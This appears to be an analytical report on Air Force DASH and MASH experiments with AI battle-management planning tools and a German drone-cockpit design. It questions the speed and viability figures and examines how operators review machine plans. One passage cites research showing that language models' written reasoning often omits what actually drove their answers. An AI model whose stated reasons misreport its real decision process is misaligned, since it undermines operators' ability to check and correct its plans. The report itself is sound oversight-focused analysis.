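The Air Force divides battle management into 13 kinds of decision, and each of the three 2025 experiments covered one of them. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, linked all three.

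| Trial | What the software did | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommended what could be done about a target | Seven times as fast as people alone | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Ranked the systems available for the task | 10 options in about 8 seconds; people took about 16 minutes for 3 | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Built a full plan, with support, routes and timing | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
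| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one operator's account | No figure published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Helped a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew | No figure published | No figure published |

The figure for DASH 1 comes from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that six companies and one Air Force team built the tools for DASH 2. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that DASH 3 had the same mix of developers, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, so this is the service's own account.

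Two officers gave different speed figures for DASH 2. The times in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and imply that the software was 120 times as fast as humans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, put the figure at sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He may have averaged several tools or timed a different part of the process.

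Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for a single problem. In practice, operators depend on the software's ranking, so the share of valid solutions near the top of the list matters more than the share across the whole list.

Ohlund also said that a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, so at least two thirds of that tool's errors had one cause. The tool's first five suggestions could all have contained the same mistake, and an operator comparing them could have taken their agreement as a sign that they were correct.

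### Who decided what was viable?

Companies applying for DASH 3 knew the broad criteria from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which listed speed, correctness, completeness and user experience and came with details of the experiment. The laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) had given the same four criteria for a forerunner of DASH 3 in September 2024.

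It is less clear whether the companies knew what would make a plan correct. The Air Force does not appear to have named the judges or published a definition of "viable and tactically valid", the standard used for the 97% figure. The closest thing to a definition comes from the 2024 event, where members of the Air Force team running it assessed the software. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* reports that the team's leader, Colonel Christopher Cannon, did not want the machine to ignore options that were "physically possible and tactically sound".

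Anyone with the fuel and timing figures can work out whether a plan is physically possible, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether it is sound. If the organisers of DASH 3 judged the plans themselves, they were grading tools they hoped would succeed. It would help to know whether they could tell which plans came from machines, because knowing the source can affect a judgement in either direction. In the Swedish air traffic control study, controllers rated solutions as safer when they believed a person had made them.

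A plan can be viable and still not be what the commander wants. The judges could mark a plan down for violating a stated goal or a known rule, but not for neglecting something the commander had never mentioned. Human planners might also have lost marks for pursuing goals that the judges did not score, like the six drone planners who set their own limits on risk.

### 97% against 48%

A simpler explanation for the operators' low score is that the task was new to them. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that the organisers deliberately gave operators problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but some of the problems involved ships or electronic signals. They had an hour, and the organisers kept them under pressure.

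People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of performance data. People often forgot or misremembered it. The company with the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97% therefore depended on that preparation as well as on the planning algorithm. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the information changed.

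The comparison is also between the best-scoring tool and people in general. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each producing viable plans 85% of the time, and judges mark 30 plans from each. The best-scoring tool will average about 93% through luck alone. Such luck cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but it could make the best-scoring tool look better than it is. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans used to calculate either percentage.

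The result is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat stressed people on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with experienced staff doing their usual work with their usual data.

### Fast plans that would not work

General Claude said that the machines' plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable", citing one that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his remarks with the enthusiasm of the official press release.

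General Claude's remarks are compatible with the later 97% figure, which came from one tool in DASH 3, a different experiment with a different task. He had blamed the two-week development time and expected the software to improve, and many of the same companies returned for DASH 3. His remarks are also compatible with the official finding that the DASH 2 software was about as accurate as people, because people may have made many mistakes too.

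Weather is the main reason for doubt. The simulation could not fully include it, so the DASH 3 organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield or delaying a flight. The best tool may therefore never have been tested on the kind of problem that the tools in DASH 2 got wrong.

Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH 3, but a search for invented facts would miss a plan that overlooks cloud, because such a plan can be flawed without containing a false statement. The airline route planner made a similar omission when it left out the chance that a gap between two storms would close.

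### Can an operator catch the remaining errors?

Both officers want a person to make the final decision. How much this protects against bad plans depends on how well the person can tell them from good ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 plans if a reviewer rejects half of the bad ones and one in ten of the good ones.

| | Tool with 97% viable plans | Tool with 70% viable plans |
|---|---|---|
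| Bad plans accepted | 15 of 30 | 150 of 300 |
| Good plans rejected | 97 of 970 | 70 of 700 |
| Share of accepted plans that are bad | 1.7% | 19% |
| Share of rejected plans that were good | 87% | 32% |

With the better tool, almost nine out of ten objections are mistaken. An operator who repeatedly found that their objections were wrong might reasonably stop objecting, and the number of bad plans remaining would then rise from 15 to 30.

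About half of the plans that people made in DASH 3 were not viable, so those people may have been poorly placed to review such plans. But checking a plan against a list of requirements is often easier than making one, so their scores as planners do not show how well they would review. In its request for proposals, the laboratory asked how accurate the human-machine team's decisions would be. But the published percentages compare the machine's plans with people's, and do not show how often operators approved a bad plan or spoiled a good one.

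Operators may also improve a plan before using it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A pass-or-fail measure can give the same failing grade to a plan that needs a small correction and one that is useless.

### The 2026 trials

The Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) joined tools from different companies so that each one's output fed the next. Errors can compound in such a chain. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, their errors are independent, and no later tool or person corrects them, the whole chain is right about 91% of the time. At 70% each, that falls to about 34%.

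Captain Adam Sochia, one of the operators, said that a task had taken 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that the team could do five or six in that time with the tool (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The team's week of practice probably accounts for some of the gain.

Operators in MASH served as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a sensible way to improve a tool, but people who helped shape it are not ideal judges of the result. Ohlund said afterwards that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous successes, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

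The July 2026 trial went further by showing developers and operators measurements of the decision process after each run. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that Ohlund now wants to give operators ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Viability will be a less useful measure for such problems, because several plans can be viable and the disagreement will be about which risks are worth taking.

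### Plans without a written objective

The Air Force has not disclosed which DASH tools used language models, though Ohlund mentioned the risk that such models could misunderstand military jargon. Whether a tool used one matters to anyone reviewing its plans, because a language model produces a plan differently from an optimizer.

An engineer can read an optimizer's objective function, change one weight and run it again. A language model writes a plan piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training. When an operator asks for a fast plan with low fuel use, this process doesn't require a fixed trade-off between time and fuel. Training has given the model tendencies, but they aren't written down as objective-function weights that an engineer could read or change.

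Testers could try to infer the weights from the model's choices. If an optimizer counts each minute saved as worth 2 kg of fuel, it will always choose a plan that is ten minutes faster unless that plan burns more than 20 kg extra. A language model might switch to the slower plan at 15 kg with one wording of the request and at 30 kg with another, in which case it has no single weight to infer.

A language model does not automatically discard plans that break a rule. It can repeat a fuel limit correctly and then produce a plan that exceeds it, so a separate program should check the plan, as JPL's simulation did for the rover drives that Claude planned.

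DefenseScoop reports that the DASH 2 software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. If a language model writes those reasons, they may not reflect how the ranking was produced. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

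An operator can test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the stated reason for choosing a drone is that it would arrive first, the operator can tell the model that the drone will be ten minutes late and ask again. If the model still chooses that drone, arrival time was probably not the deciding factor. Designers can also limit the language model to translating the operator's words into goals and constraints, and leave the planning to an optimizer. The objective is then written out again, and the operator can check the translation.

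### A German cockpit for managing drones

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) are designing a display for a pilot who has even less time than a battle manager. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a fighter cockpit from which one pilot manages several drones. The planning system gathers information and calculates plans for all the aircraft. The pilot sets objectives and priorities, monitors progress, and makes the decisions that need human judgement.

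Like MiDAS, the display is based on an abstraction hierarchy, which the researchers built with military pilots. The top level shows the plan's expected success rate. The second shows compliance with the mission's objectives and the level of risk, and the third has icons for matters such as timing, use of resources and danger to the drones. These three levels are always visible. Clicking an icon opens details, such as a timeline of each drone's tasks.

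The icons are grey when there are no problems and turn yellow or red as problems grow. When the current plan has problems, the system shows alternatives side by side, using the same bars and icons. The pilot can also display two alternatives on the map in different colours.

The single success rate could hide the choice that matters most. In the example Ernst and colleagues give, a plan with 60% compliance and 80% risk has a success rate of 40%. They describe the rate as a sum of the two measures but give no formula. One that fits is the average of compliance and safety, where safety is 100 minus risk:

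$$\frac{60 + (100 - 80)}{2} = 40$$

By this formula, a bold plan with 90% compliance and 60% risk would score 65%, the same as a cautious plan with 50% compliance and 20% risk. A pilot could use the two lower bars to tell the plans apart, but not the top one. The formula also gives compliance and risk equal weight, which a pilot might not.

Grey icons have a similar limitation. They show that a plan is within preset limits, so a plan that neglects one of the pilot's unstated goals can still appear to have no problems.

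Pilots can choose one of the proposed plans or adapt it by hand. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, asked German Air Force pilots how they would like to do this. The pilots wanted to change a plan at the upper levels of the hierarchy, for example by adjusting the acceptable risk, and leave the drones to work out the rest. They also wanted to add no-fly zones and standing rules such as "Always keep 50% of UAV within X miles to ownship", which would keep half the drones near the pilot's own aircraft. If the planner could interpret such rules, pilots could make an implicit goal explicit in a single sentence.

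So far the evaluation consists of one workshop with a mock-up. The pilots liked the layout and understood the bars and icons, but found the risk information too detailed. They wanted more shown on the map and disliked the text-based task schedule. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues do not report how many pilots took part. They plan to revise the design and then test it in a realistic flight simulator.

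Earlier simulator studies of the same icon style had good results with airline and drone pilots, but those pilots were looking for aircraft faults, which is easier to score than a choice between two plans. The mock-up also assumes a planning system that can estimate success and risk reliably. The bars would look the same if a language model supplied the percentages without calculating them.
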